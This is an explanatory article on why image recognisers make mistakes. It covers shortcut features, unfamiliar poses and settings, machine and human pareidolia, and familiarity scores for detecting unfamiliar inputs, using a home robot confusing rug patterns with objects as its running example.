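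The explanations also differ on where the bias comes from. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found little of it in linear models, while Puli and colleagues derive it in a linear model. Both can be right because the result depends on the data. The linear classifier relied on texture when the data contained the quirks, but eventually relied on shape when they were absent. Geirhos and colleagues say that the network's design, the training data, the loss function and the method of adjusting the weights jointly influence what a network learns, which seems more plausible than any single cause.

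### Whether "shortcut" explains anything

A sceptic could object that "shortcut" is just a name for a feature that has already failed. If a robot mistakes a rug for an obstacle, its designers can always say it learned a shortcut, and if it doesn't, they can say it learned the intended rule. The objection has some basis, because Geirhos and colleagues identify shortcuts by their failure on different data and acknowledge that people decide which rule is intended. They also recommend tests that are difficult for most current models, so researchers who follow this advice will tend to find failures.

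The objection holds for explanations offered only after a failure, but some researchers made a prediction first. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the background was a shortcut, so they changed it and measured the loss of accuracy. The one-pixel experiment is even stronger evidence, because the researchers planted the feature themselves and the network then relied on it.

Bersch and colleagues found more mixed results. Their measure of mismatch predicted a decline in all 35 models, but measures based on a dictionary or on CLIP's text features produced different curves. A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the results can find a pattern too easily.

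To make a useful prediction, researchers would have to name the feature before the test. They would measure how often it predicts the label in the training data and how easily a network learns that feature alone. They could then predict which new pictures will cause errors and which changes to the training data will reduce them. If the errors occur equally often on pictures without the feature, the explanation is wrong.

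### A visible edge on a plain floor

A home robot could plausibly learn the shortcut "a visible edge on the floor means an obstacle". Suppose most of its training pictures show plain floors, so that 95% of the strong edges on the floor belong to cables, shoes and other objects, and the other 5% to rugs and tiles. A dark edge on a pale floor is easy to detect, while the signs that distinguish a cable from a woven line, such as a narrow shadow or a slight thickness, are faint. Training could therefore favour the edge, just as it can favour a strong texture over a weak shape feature.

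A test on more pictures from similar homes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the edge rule would be right for about 95% of the strong edges. Now suppose the robot enters a room with a patterned rug, where 20 strong edges belong to objects and 980 to the pattern. The rule is right for only 2% of them. The robot's software hasn't changed, but strong edges no longer usually belong to obstacles, as they did in its training pictures.

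These numbers are invented, and no published experiment seems to have tested this shortcut in a home robot, but a manufacturer could test the hypothesis. If it is right, false alarms should become less common as the contrast of a rug's pattern falls, even if the pattern stays the same. The robot should also miss more real objects with faint edges, such as a white cable on a white floor. A general tendency to report too many obstacles would not cause those misses.

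The hypothesis also predicts that adding thousands more pictures of plain floors would make little difference, because edges would still predict obstacles. Adding pictures of bare patterned floors should reduce false alarms, including on patterns that weren't in the training pictures. The manufacturer would also need pictures of cables and shoes on those floors. Otherwise the recogniser could learn that a patterned floor means no obstacle, and the robot might drive over a cable on the rug.

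## Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses and settings

A classifier trained to recognise chairs may mistake a striped rug for a chair and miss a real chair lying on its side in the same room. It labels an image "chair" when that label scores higher than any other on its list, regardless of whether the image shows something made to be sat on.

### Categories as regions

A network that computes 2,048 features for an image places the image at a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Each category's logit is usually a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so each category is a region of this space, and a flat boundary separates any two categories. Training moves the boundaries until most of the training photographs are on the correct side. The training data doesn't directly fix where the boundaries lie in parts of the space that contain no training photographs.

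Suppose a simple system has one feature, which measures how many parallel bars stand upright in the image, and reports a chair when

score = bars − 2

is above zero. An upright chair, with its legs and back slats, has a value of 4 for bars, a striped rug has 3, and an overturned chair has 1. The system reports the upright chair and the rug, and misses the overturned chair. Subtracting 3.5 instead of 2 gets rid of the rug but still misses the overturned chair. Subtracting 0.5 finds both chairs but keeps the rug. The region is too wide and too narrow at once, so making it larger or smaller can't correct both errors.

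The system needs another feature, such as the shadow an object casts on the floor. If this is 1 for the upright chair, 0 for the rug and 3 for the overturned chair, then

score = bars + 2 × shadow − 4

gives 2, −1 and 3, which are all on the correct side of zero. But if every chair in the training pictures stood upright and every rug was plain, the bars would have been a shortcut feature, and the system might never have learned to use the shadow.

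These regions depend on which photographs people happened to take. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, point out that standard collections come largely from sites such as Flickr, where people post pictures they want to share. This leaves out many backgrounds, angles and kinds of lighting. *Objaverse* (2022), which describes a collection of 3D models, gives the example that few people would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) adds that adults with handheld cameras take most online pictures, which limits the viewpoints further.

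### Household objects at controlled angles

To measure the effect of these habits, Barbu and colleagues paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an object from a short list. An app then randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees, or from the side) and one of 50 rotations. It showed the required position with an animated box rather than a picture of the object, to avoid influencing which chair or teapot the worker chose. The researchers checked every image and kept 50,000 of 95,824, covering 313 categories.

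ImageNet includes 113 of these categories. Six ImageNet classifiers released between 2012 and 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse on them than on ImageNet's own pictures. The newer classifiers did better on both tests, but the gap remained large.

Unusual poses were only one cause of the original drop, and clutter probably explains much of it. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, found that models did about 20 to 30% better when they received only the part of the picture containing the object. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ImageNet pictures often show a single isolated object, while ObjectNet pictures contain several. A few of the objects were also hard for people to recognise.

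### Turning an object a few degrees

Computer graphics allow finer control over pose. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet categories, including school buses and traffic lights, on a plain background. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled 83% of the images showing ordinary views, so the rendering itself wasn't a serious problem. When the objects were randomly rotated and positioned, the classifier's median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

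That number exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the random positions also changed each object's distance from the camera, and most of the correct answers were for nearby objects. The researchers also accept that naming an object from any possible pose is an ill-posed task.

Their tests that changed one thing at a time are more convincing. They started from poses that Inception-v3 had recognised and tried 100 random values for the object's pitch (its forward or backward tilt). The classifier typically failed 83% of the time, and the smallest tilt that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees. It was far more accurate on balls, which look much the same from every side.

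A classifier has to choose some label, so every missed object was also a false alarm for another category. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, 797 of them with a confidence above 70% at least once. The region for "school bus" was evidently too narrow to include an overturned bus, and many other categories had regions wide enough to include it.

Other networks had similar weaknesses. AlexNet and ResNet-50 mislabelled more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence, although they usually gave a different wrong label. The object detector YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses tested for the 13 objects it had been trained to find.

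Alcorn and colleagues then added the difficult poses to AlexNet's training data. Its error on new poses of the same 30 models fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other models from the same categories it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned what those particular buses and traffic lights look like from odd angles, and very little of this carried over to other models. The experiment used only 30 models, so it can't show how much training on thousands would help. *Objaverse* provides many more models, and in its tests, which used 12 random views of each object, accuracy also fell sharply for unusual orientations.

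### Photographs selected because a classifier failed

Ordinary photographs can cause the same errors. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. The researchers downloaded pictures and deleted any picture if either of two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled it correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear pictures from the rest by hand. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of the test set correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard pictures from the same categories. The researchers estimate that the graduate students who built the test would score about 90% on it.

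The researchers deliberately kept photographs that were misclassified, so the 2.17% isn't an estimate of how often classifiers fail in general. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, for example, only 8,925, or 11%, passed the filter.

The pictures also show networks applying some categories too broadly. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and found that thin radiating lines could lead a network to label a picture "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders. Networks also seemed to associate wood with nails. A sunburst rug has radiating lines, and many floors are wooden, so both errors could plausibly occur in a home.

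Training on pictures in borrowed styles, which had greatly raised shape bias, added only 0.13 percentage points to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A. First training it on about ten times as many labelled pictures raised its accuracy to 11.4%. A larger ResNet with redesigned internal blocks reached 22.4%, and a vision transformer called DeiT reached 28.2%. Part of DeiT's advantage may come from the test's filter, which selected images that ResNet-50 got wrong. A very different network might not make the same mistakes.

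### An elephant in the living room

A familiar object can also cause errors by appearing in an unexpected place. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room, and moved it around. Both pictures came from COCO, the collection used to train their object detector, a version of Faster R-CNN. The detector missed the elephant in several positions and labelled it a chair in another. With the elephant in some positions, the detector also no longer reported a cup or a book, and in one it reported a chair as a couch.

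To find out how common such changes were, the researchers pasted objects at closely spaced positions in 29 pictures and compared the detector's boxes before and after. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that every original box was still in place with the same label. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of the positions. When they excluded positions where the pasted object covered any of the original detections, the figure fell to 4.5%. Most of the large changes were therefore probably caused by the pasted object hiding another, but some occurred at a distance.

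Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. Detectors commonly delete a box that overlaps a more confident one, so hiding an object can bring back a box that the object's own box had suppressed, and the change can spread across the picture. A detector also takes features from a whole rectangle, including any background inside it, and often from outside the rectangle too. In one picture, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blacking out everything except the cat changed the label to "cat", and adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

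The pasted objects had unnaturally sharp edges, which may have caused some of the errors. But the rectangle around a real shoe on a patterned rug also contains part of the pattern, so the rug could change the shoe's label as well as make the system detect a shoe that isn't there.

### Which gaps have closed

The best image networks now do about as well on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from Meta that learned by matching images with text. An intermediate version scored 85.8% on pictures from the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and 83.3% on ImageNet's test pictures. The comparison may overstate how well the network handles ObjectNet, because ImageNet has about nine times as many categories to confuse.

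The finished model averaged 86.6% on a group of robustness tests. If these are the same six used during development, which include ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model must have scored about 70% or higher on ImageNet-A, even if it averaged 90% on the other five. A ResNet-50's score of 2.17% therefore no longer describes the best networks, though a home robot may use a much smaller one.

Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models on Alcorn's rotated objects or Rosenfeld's pasted ones. *AdaLoop* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested commercial models on 24 artificial visual tasks, such as completing jigsaws and imagining folded shapes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard questions and 80.6% on a set designed to be out of distribution. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. None of the models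 had special training for these tasks, so the scores may have dropped because the second set is harder. The tasks also don't involve recognising household objects.

Bolya and colleagues provide some evidence about what produced the gains. They changed the training method step by step while keeping the same 2.3 billion training pictures and amount of computation. Six of the changes together raised the average score on the six tests by 5.7 percentage points. A higher final image resolution, for example, added 1.4 points to this average but only 0.5 to ImageNet accuracy. Larger models and longer training also helped.

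Training on more varied pictures also seems to help. Heavy random cropping, changes in brightness and colour, and mirror images together added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Further training on about 17 million videos, with their titles and descriptions, raised the ObjectNet score from 85.8% to 87.1% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. Videos may help because they show objects from more angles, but the text also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Cropping may make networks more likely to mistake a shaggy rug for something else, since in earlier experiments it made them rely more on texture.

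The contribution of text is the least clear, because every version in these experiments learned from captions. DINOv2's high score on the visual anagrams suggests that captions aren't essential.

### Test pictures in the training data

A model can also score well because the test pictures were in its training data. Before ObjectNet, researchers had found that ImageNet overlapped with a popular collection of bird photographs. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture, and testers remove it just before use. The border makes it possible to find copies in a training set, but only if someone searches for them. ObjectNet's licence also forbids using the pictures to adjust any model's weights.

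ImageNet-A's pictures are more likely to be in a model's training data. They came from public sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, often with tags naming their contents, so a model trained on billions of web images may have trained on some of the originals. Training on similar pictures alone probably wouldn't have been enough for a high score. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still got less than 2% of the remainder right.

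Leakage also probably doesn't explain the gains from Bolya's changes in method, because every version trained on the same pictures. A better method might still memorise more of them, though. Rendered objects avoid most of this problem because researchers can generate new images for each test.

### The view from near the floor

ObjectNet leaves a robot vacuum's view largely untested, because the objects in its pictures are mostly whole and centred. Suppose the robot's camera is 10 cm above the floor and can see up to 25 degrees above the horizontal. From 1 m away, it can see a chair up to a height of about 57 cm, which includes the underside of the seat at 45 cm. From 50 cm away, it can see only up to about 33 cm, so the chair's legs appear as a few vertical bars that continue past the top of the picture.

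A robot that can see only a chair's legs will recognise the chair only if its chair category includes bare legs. But a dark stripe on a rug can look like a chair leg, because a stripe that runs straight away from the camera also appears as a vertical bar in the image. Widening the category to prevent collisions with chairs could therefore cause more false alarms on rugs.

In *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World*, Antonazzi, Luperto and colleagues (2024) measured how a robot's viewpoint affects door detection. They trained three object detectors on about 3,000 photographs from human viewpoints, which mostly showed whole doors in the centre of the frame. They also trained the detectors on 5,457 simulated robot views, made from 3D scans of real buildings with the camera at 10 cm or 70 cm. They then tested the detectors on pictures a real robot took in four buildings,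 and repeated the tests after further training on different shares of each building's pictures.

The table gives the results for the one private home, averaged over the three detectors and counting only reports with at least 75% confidence. "Doors found" means doors that the detector located and correctly labelled open or closed. False alarms are doors reported where there were none, given as a percentage of the number of real doors.

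| Original training pictures | Local pictures added | Doors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human viewpoint | None | 22% | 8% |
| Human viewpoint | 15% | 64% | 18% |
| Human viewpoint | 75% | 91% | 5% |
| Simulated robot viewpoint | None | 27% | 7% |
| Simulated robot viewpoint | 15% | 77% | 14% |
| Simulated robot viewpoint | 75% | 96% | 4% |
| Both | None | 39% | 12% |
| Both | 15% | 78% | 18% |
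| Both | 75% | 96% | 3% |

The robot's viewpoint helped, but not for every detector. Before any local training, DETR found 40% of the home's doors after training on simulated robot views and 20% after training on human photographs. Faster R-CNN did worse with the simulated views, finding 18% of the doors, compared with 35% after training on the photographs. Antonazzi and colleagues think Faster R-CNN was more sensitive to the lower realism of the simulated pictures. Another 35,000 robot views from a less realistic simulator were almost useless, so a low camera angle can't make up for artificial-looking pictures.

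The detectors improved most when trained on pictures from the building where they would be used. Labelling 15% of the pictures from a new building, about 80 images, took one person roughly half an hour. The test pictures came from the same tours of the building, at one frame per second, so many probably showed the same doors from nearly the same positions as the training pictures. The scores are therefore better than they would be for unfamiliar doors, but a home robot passes the same doors every day. Most of the benefit remained in new pictures taken at night or with people blocking the view. Training on pictures from other buildings helped much less, and adding more of them eventually made the detectors worse.

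Text prompts didn't solve the problem either. In preliminary trials, the researchers asked two detectors that accept written prompts to find an "open door" and a "closed door". Both detectors could find doors, but they often reported the same door as open and closed with similar confidence.

In the home, the first local pictures increased false alarms as well as the number of doors found. With the human photographs, for example, false alarms rose from 8% to 18%, then fell to 5% with more local pictures. The first examples of half-hidden doors may have widened the category enough to include some walls and cupboards, and further pictures of the same rooms may have taught the detectors to exclude them. If so, adding a few pictures of chair legs to a robot's training data should at first increase false alarms on striped rugs, unless the manufacturer adds pictures of the rugs too.

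## How people and machines see things in patterns

People also find familiar things in patterns, such as a face in an electrical outlet or an animal in a cloud. Psychologists call this pareidolia, which means seeing something meaningful, often a face, in a random or ambiguous pattern. The usual explanation is that expectation outweighs weak evidence. Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

odds of a face after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

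Expectations matter most when a picture is unclear, because the evidence it provides is weak. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the picture would be if it contained a face than if it didn't. Suppose a blotch in visual noise is twice as likely in a picture with a face as in one without. Someone who expects faces in 1% of the pictures should then put the chance of a face at about 2%, but someone who expects them in half the pictures should put it at 67%. If the picture is instead a clear photograph of a bare wall, which is 100 times as likely without a face, even the second person's estimate should fall to about 1%.

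Psychologists study this effect with images of pure noise. *No common factor for illusory percepts* used the same noise images in two tasks, one in which people expected faces and one in which they expected letters. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), citing earlier experiments in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, write that people who expect faces or letters report seeing them in about a third of pure-noise images. The procedure can encourage such reports. In *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, for example, nine people first received training meant to make them detect more faces.

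### Face detectors and illusory faces

*Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) tested whether machines also find faces in objects. The team collected about 5,000 web pictures of things that look like faces and removed pictures of real people and animals. One person drew a box around each illusory face. The team then tested two versions of RetinaFace, a face detector trained on photographs of people. The table gives RetinaFace's average precision on the illusory faces after different kinds of further training.

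| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The original detectors missed most of the faces that people see, so they were less prone to pareidolia than people. For ResNet-50, training on animal faces closed half of the performance gap between training on human faces and training on illusory faces. For MobileNet, it closed less than a third. Neither figure measures the distance to human performance, because human annotations served as the correct answers.

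Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in objects partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals as well as other people. Their experiment shows only that a detector trained on a wider variety of faces detects more illusory ones. Adding blur, noise and fog to the training pictures increased these detections only slightly, so the variety of faces seems to matter more than the variety of viewing conditions.

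When a face detector raises a false alarm by mistaking part of an image for a face, people also find that part slightly face-like. In *Faces in Places*, eight people saw pairs of image patches for a fiftieth of a second and looked towards the one that seemed to be a face. One patch was a false alarm from Viola–Jones, an older detector, and the other was a similar patch it had rejected. People chose the false alarm 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

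### Which patterns produce faces

Hamilton and colleagues also model mathematically why some textures produce faces and others don't. In one version, a face needs four different features, such as two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region. The model scatters features of each type at random, with an average of λ per region. A face appears only if every region contains exactly one feature of the right type and none of the other three.

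The chance that a region contains exactly one feature of the right type is λ × exp(−λ), and the chance that it contains none of a given wrong type is exp(−λ). Multiplying these chances over all four regions gives:

probability of a face = λ⁴ × exp(−16λ)

This probability is highest when λ is 1/4, because the four regions together then contain four features on average, the number a face needs. At that density, it is about 1 in 14,000 for any one position in the image. It is about 25 times lower when λ is 0.05, because a surface that plain usually has too few features to form a face. It is more than 600 times lower when λ is 1, because a surface that busy nearly always has an extra feature in the wrong place.

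To test this prediction, the researchers showed 14 people noise images that ranged from large soft blobs to fine grain, and asked them to count the faces in each, including animal faces. Both the participants and the face detectors reported the most faces in images with a medium level of detail. Asking people to count faces probably raised their totals, but it doesn't explain why the totals peaked at that level.

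Adapting the same formula to objects with fewer parts gives a peak probability of about 3% for an object that needs two features and 37% for an object that needs one. If a robot's recogniser needs little more than a long dark line to report a cable, patterns should cause false detections of cables far more often than of faces.

Rug patterns repeat, so if one medallion happens to look like a face, all its copies do too. Many rugs are also symmetrical, like faces. In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, eight people marked more than 1,000 faces they saw in mirror-symmetric noise.

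### Whether the answer "human" depends on a face

*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used Hamilton's pictures to test whether six models call an illusory face "human" because of the way its parts are arranged. Each model sorted the images into five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. Five of the models received text that described the first four categories as kinds of face and "other" as "none of the above". The sixth, an ordinary vision transformer, received no text and compared each image's features with those of labelled examples.

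The researchers chose 400 illusory faces described in the dataset as something other than human. For each face, they made three comparison images: another part of the same photograph, the face cut into 64 shuffled tiles, and a blank patch of the face's average colour. If the arrangement of a face leads a model to answer "human", the model should give that answer less often for all three comparison images than for the original face. The table shows how often each model answered "human".

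| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Blank patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Vision transformer | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

Only LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM answered "human" mainly because of the arrangement. Qwen2-VL gave that answer for every blank patch and when it received no image. Both CLIP models gave it far more often for shuffled faces than for intact ones. RetinaFace detected only about 1% of the dataset's illusory faces.

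The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When LLaVA-1.5 received only the category names, it classified 11% of the illusory faces as human. When the prompt added that the image might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include such patterns, the model classified 96% of the illusory faces and every blank patch as human.

CLIP improved when the researchers gave it four descriptions of each category and described "other" with phrases such as "household objects without a face". With these changes, the smaller CLIP model classified 36% of the illusory faces as human, 22% of the shuffled ones, and none of the blank patches. CLIP selects the text that best matches an image, and "none of the above" doesn't describe anything an image could show. A designer who uses CLIP to check a robot's pictures would therefore probably get better results with the option "a patterned rug"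 than with "no object".

These models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The claim that people see these faces as non-human rests largely on one annotator's labels. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, a study of eight macaques, reports that brain cells that respond to faces can, like machines, respond to parts rather than their arrangement.

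### Patterns in a network's own features

Lin and colleagues studied vision transformers that had learned from images without labels, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. They gave each network an image of white noise, in which every pixel's value is independent of its neighbours'. The network computed hundreds of features for each patch. The researchers found the combinations of features that varied most between patches, mapped their values across the image, and measured how similar the values of neighbouring patches were. Because the patches didn't overlap and the pixels were independent, any smooth pattern in these maps had to come from the network.

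DINOv3 produced smooth waves, DINOv2 produced grid-like patterns, and their predecessor, DINO, produced only a faint gradient. In the last layer, 22% of DINO's response was the same for different noise images, compared with 76% for DINOv2 and 95% for DINOv3.

The same combinations of features accounted for much of the variation in ordinary photographs, which caused problems for programs that find objects by grouping patches with similar features. Weakening these combinations in a medium-sized DINOv3 let such a program locate an object in 68.1% of photographs, up from 42.5%.

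Lin and colleagues traced the effect to a training task in which the network predicts the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether their training included this task, and the patterns stayed much stronger in the networks trained with it. They compare this to human pareidolia, because the task trains a network to predict certain content where it has no evidence.

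The comparison is only an analogy, because the test didn't require the networks to name objects, and the patterns in their feature maps were waves, not faces or shoes. Part of the pattern may record each patch's position, which a vision transformer receives along with the patch's contents. A classifier that uses these features could also learn to ignore the pattern. The result isn't evidence that a robot would mistake a rug for a shoe, though it might matter for a robot that separates objects from the floor by grouping similar patches.

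### People guessing a machine's labels

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess the labels that networks give to fooling images. They used 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. When participants chose between AlexNet's label for a pattern and a label taken at random from another pattern, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. In another experiment, participants answered the question "What is this?" by choosing from all 48 labels, and 90% of them agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images.

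The 90% is the share of participants counted as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with AlexNet on only about 10% of the patterns, or five out of 48. Guessing would give 2%. Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone with at least two matches, and half of those with one. By that method, about 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing even if they had been blindfolded and guessing.

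Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people recognised an object in the patterns or just ruled out unlikely labels. They showed new participants ten of the patterns, each with four labels. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels named objects that shared a visible feature with the pattern, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing an orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was more than 99% confident in its label for each pattern, even though it chose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

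This comparison is somewhat unfair to people because the evolutionary search had tuned the patterns to AlexNet, and the researchers chose the competing labels because they looked plausible to people. But Dujmović and colleagues also tested images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Those images are less likely to depend on the quirks of one network, yet with competing labels, people still agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. People can often see which broad features led to a label, but they rarely see the same object.

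### A strange perception or a forced answer

A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier can't make this distinction because it has to choose the best label from its list. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the machine's error may be less strange than it seems, since people who had to follow the same rule might also call the cloud a dog.

Some of Chen's results support this explanation. When Qwen2-VL had to choose a category, it called 59% of the shuffled faces human. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 of them in a few words, it mentioned a face or person only once and otherwise described things such as mosaics.

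But Qwen2-VL also described a person in all 20 blank patches it received, although it was free to say they were blank. Forced choice can't explain that error, or the aeroplanes that YOLOv5 detected on a decorated pot when it could have reported nothing. Forced choice also doesn't explain why people and networks usually choose different labels from the same list.

People usually know that a face they see in a pattern isn't really a face, and this is the difference that matters most for a robot. Clinical tests of pareidolia depend on whether the person knows this. In *The Pareidolia Test* (2016), people describe blurred scenes. If someone says part of a scene looks like an object, the examiner asks whether the object is really there, and counts the answer as an illusion only if the person says yes. *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's disease*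 applied the same rule to faces in noise.

A person can notice that a rug medallion looks like a shoe and still walk across it. A robot's recogniser may output only the label "shoe" and a confidence score. These don't distinguish the medallion from a real shoe, so the robot may drive around both.

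## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Designers can add a familiarity score to a recogniser's label and confidence. The score estimates how closely an image resembles the training pictures. The system uses the label only if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise flags the image as unfamiliar.

Researchers usually report two measures of how well a score separates known images from unfamiliar ones. One is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

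The other measure is the false-positive rate when the system accepts 95% of known images. Suppose a test has 100 photographs of shoes, socks and cables, and 50 of bare rugs. The designers set the threshold so that 95 of the object photographs score above it. If 15 of the rug photographs also score above it, the false-positive rate is 15 / 50, or 30%. The system would label those 15 rugs as objects and reject five photographs of real objects as unfamiliar.

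*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 methods under the same conditions. It defines the false-positive rate the other way round, as the share of known images the system flags by mistake when it is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is the same under both definitions. All the false-positive rates below are shares of unfamiliar images accepted as known.

### Scores based on the logits

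The simplest familiarity score is the highest softmax probability:

score = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

A low top softmax probability flags a rug that fits several categories about equally well. But the top probability can't show that a rug fits all of them badly, because softmax uses only the differences between logits. The medallion, with logits of (−8, −12, −12), therefore gets the same top probability of 96% as the real shoe, with logits of (4, 0, 0).

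The energy score also uses the size of the logits:

score = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The score is about 4.0 for the shoe and −8.0 for the medallion, so a threshold of 0 would separate them. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a gap. The score also rises when a pattern produces stronger features. A bold black-and-white rug with logits of (10, 5, 0) would score about 10.0 and so look more familiar than the shoe.

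A method called ReAct caps unusually large feature values before it computes an energy score. A more drastic method scales every image's features to the same overall length. Park and colleagues (2026) tried this with the energy score in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using a network trained on 200 ImageNet categories, and the AUROC fell from 87.5% to 64.9%. The length of the features therefore contains useful information about familiarity, although a bold pattern can make it misleading.

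### Distance from the training pictures

Another approach is to measure how far an image's features are from those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, allows for how much each feature normally varies. If h is the list of the image's features, μ the average features of a category, and Σ a table of how the features vary together, then

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

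The system computes this distance for every category and uses the smallest one to decide whether to accept the image. When the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds the results.

Suppose a network has one feature for an oval outline and one for a shadow. Training shoes average 4 for outline and 3 for shadow, with variances of 1 and 0.25. A new shoe with values of 5 and 2.5 has a squared distance from the average shoe of 1/1 + 0.25/0.25, or 2. A medallion with values of 4 and 0 has a squared distance of 0/1 + 9/0.25, or 36. The system can flag the medallion even though its outline value matches the average shoe's.

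This works only if the network has a shadow feature, because a distance method can detect an unusual combination of features but not a difference that the features don't record. If the network learned to recognise shoes by their outlines alone, the medallion's distance would be zero.

One variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes the image's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training pictures as a whole. Nearest-neighbour methods instead use the distance to the closest individual training pictures.

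Distance methods can also fail on very simple images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested familiarity scores on plain black, white and grey pictures. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance classed all of them as familiar, while the highest softmax probability flagged them all as unfamiliar. With a vision transformer trained on a larger collection of images, the Mahalanobis distance also flagged them all. A robot's camera could produce a nearly black picture when a dark sofa blocks its view, so designers need to test the combination of network and score they plan to use.

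### Training on examples of unfamiliar things

Designers can also show the network outliers during training, which are pictures that belong to none of its categories. For each outlier, a method called outlier exposure adds a term to the loss:

outlier loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

This is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With three categories, it is 1.10 for equal probabilities and 2.70 when the network is 96% confident that the medallion is a shoe. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence on outliers, which makes the highest softmax probability a better familiarity score.

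The choice of outliers matters. Training on noise hardly helped Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with photographs of classrooms. Zhang and colleagues used photographs of objects as outliers, which raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8% on unfamiliar pictures that resembled the training pictures, and from 90.7% to 96.0% on very different ones, including textures.

The results were less encouraging for a network trained on 200 ImageNet categories, with pictures from the other 800 as outliers. The AUROC rose from 83.3% to 84.8% on pictures similar to the training ones but fell from 90.1% to 89.0% on more different ones. Learning to flag unfamiliar objects may not help much with unfamiliar surfaces, so the outliers used to train a robot's vision system should probably include bare patterned floors.

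### Photographs of textures as a test

The standard test with images most like a photograph of a bare rug is the Describable Textures Dataset, often called Textures. According to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), it contains 5,640 photographs in 47 categories, including striped, dotted and cracked. Researchers use it as a source of unfamiliar images for classifiers whose categories are mostly objects.

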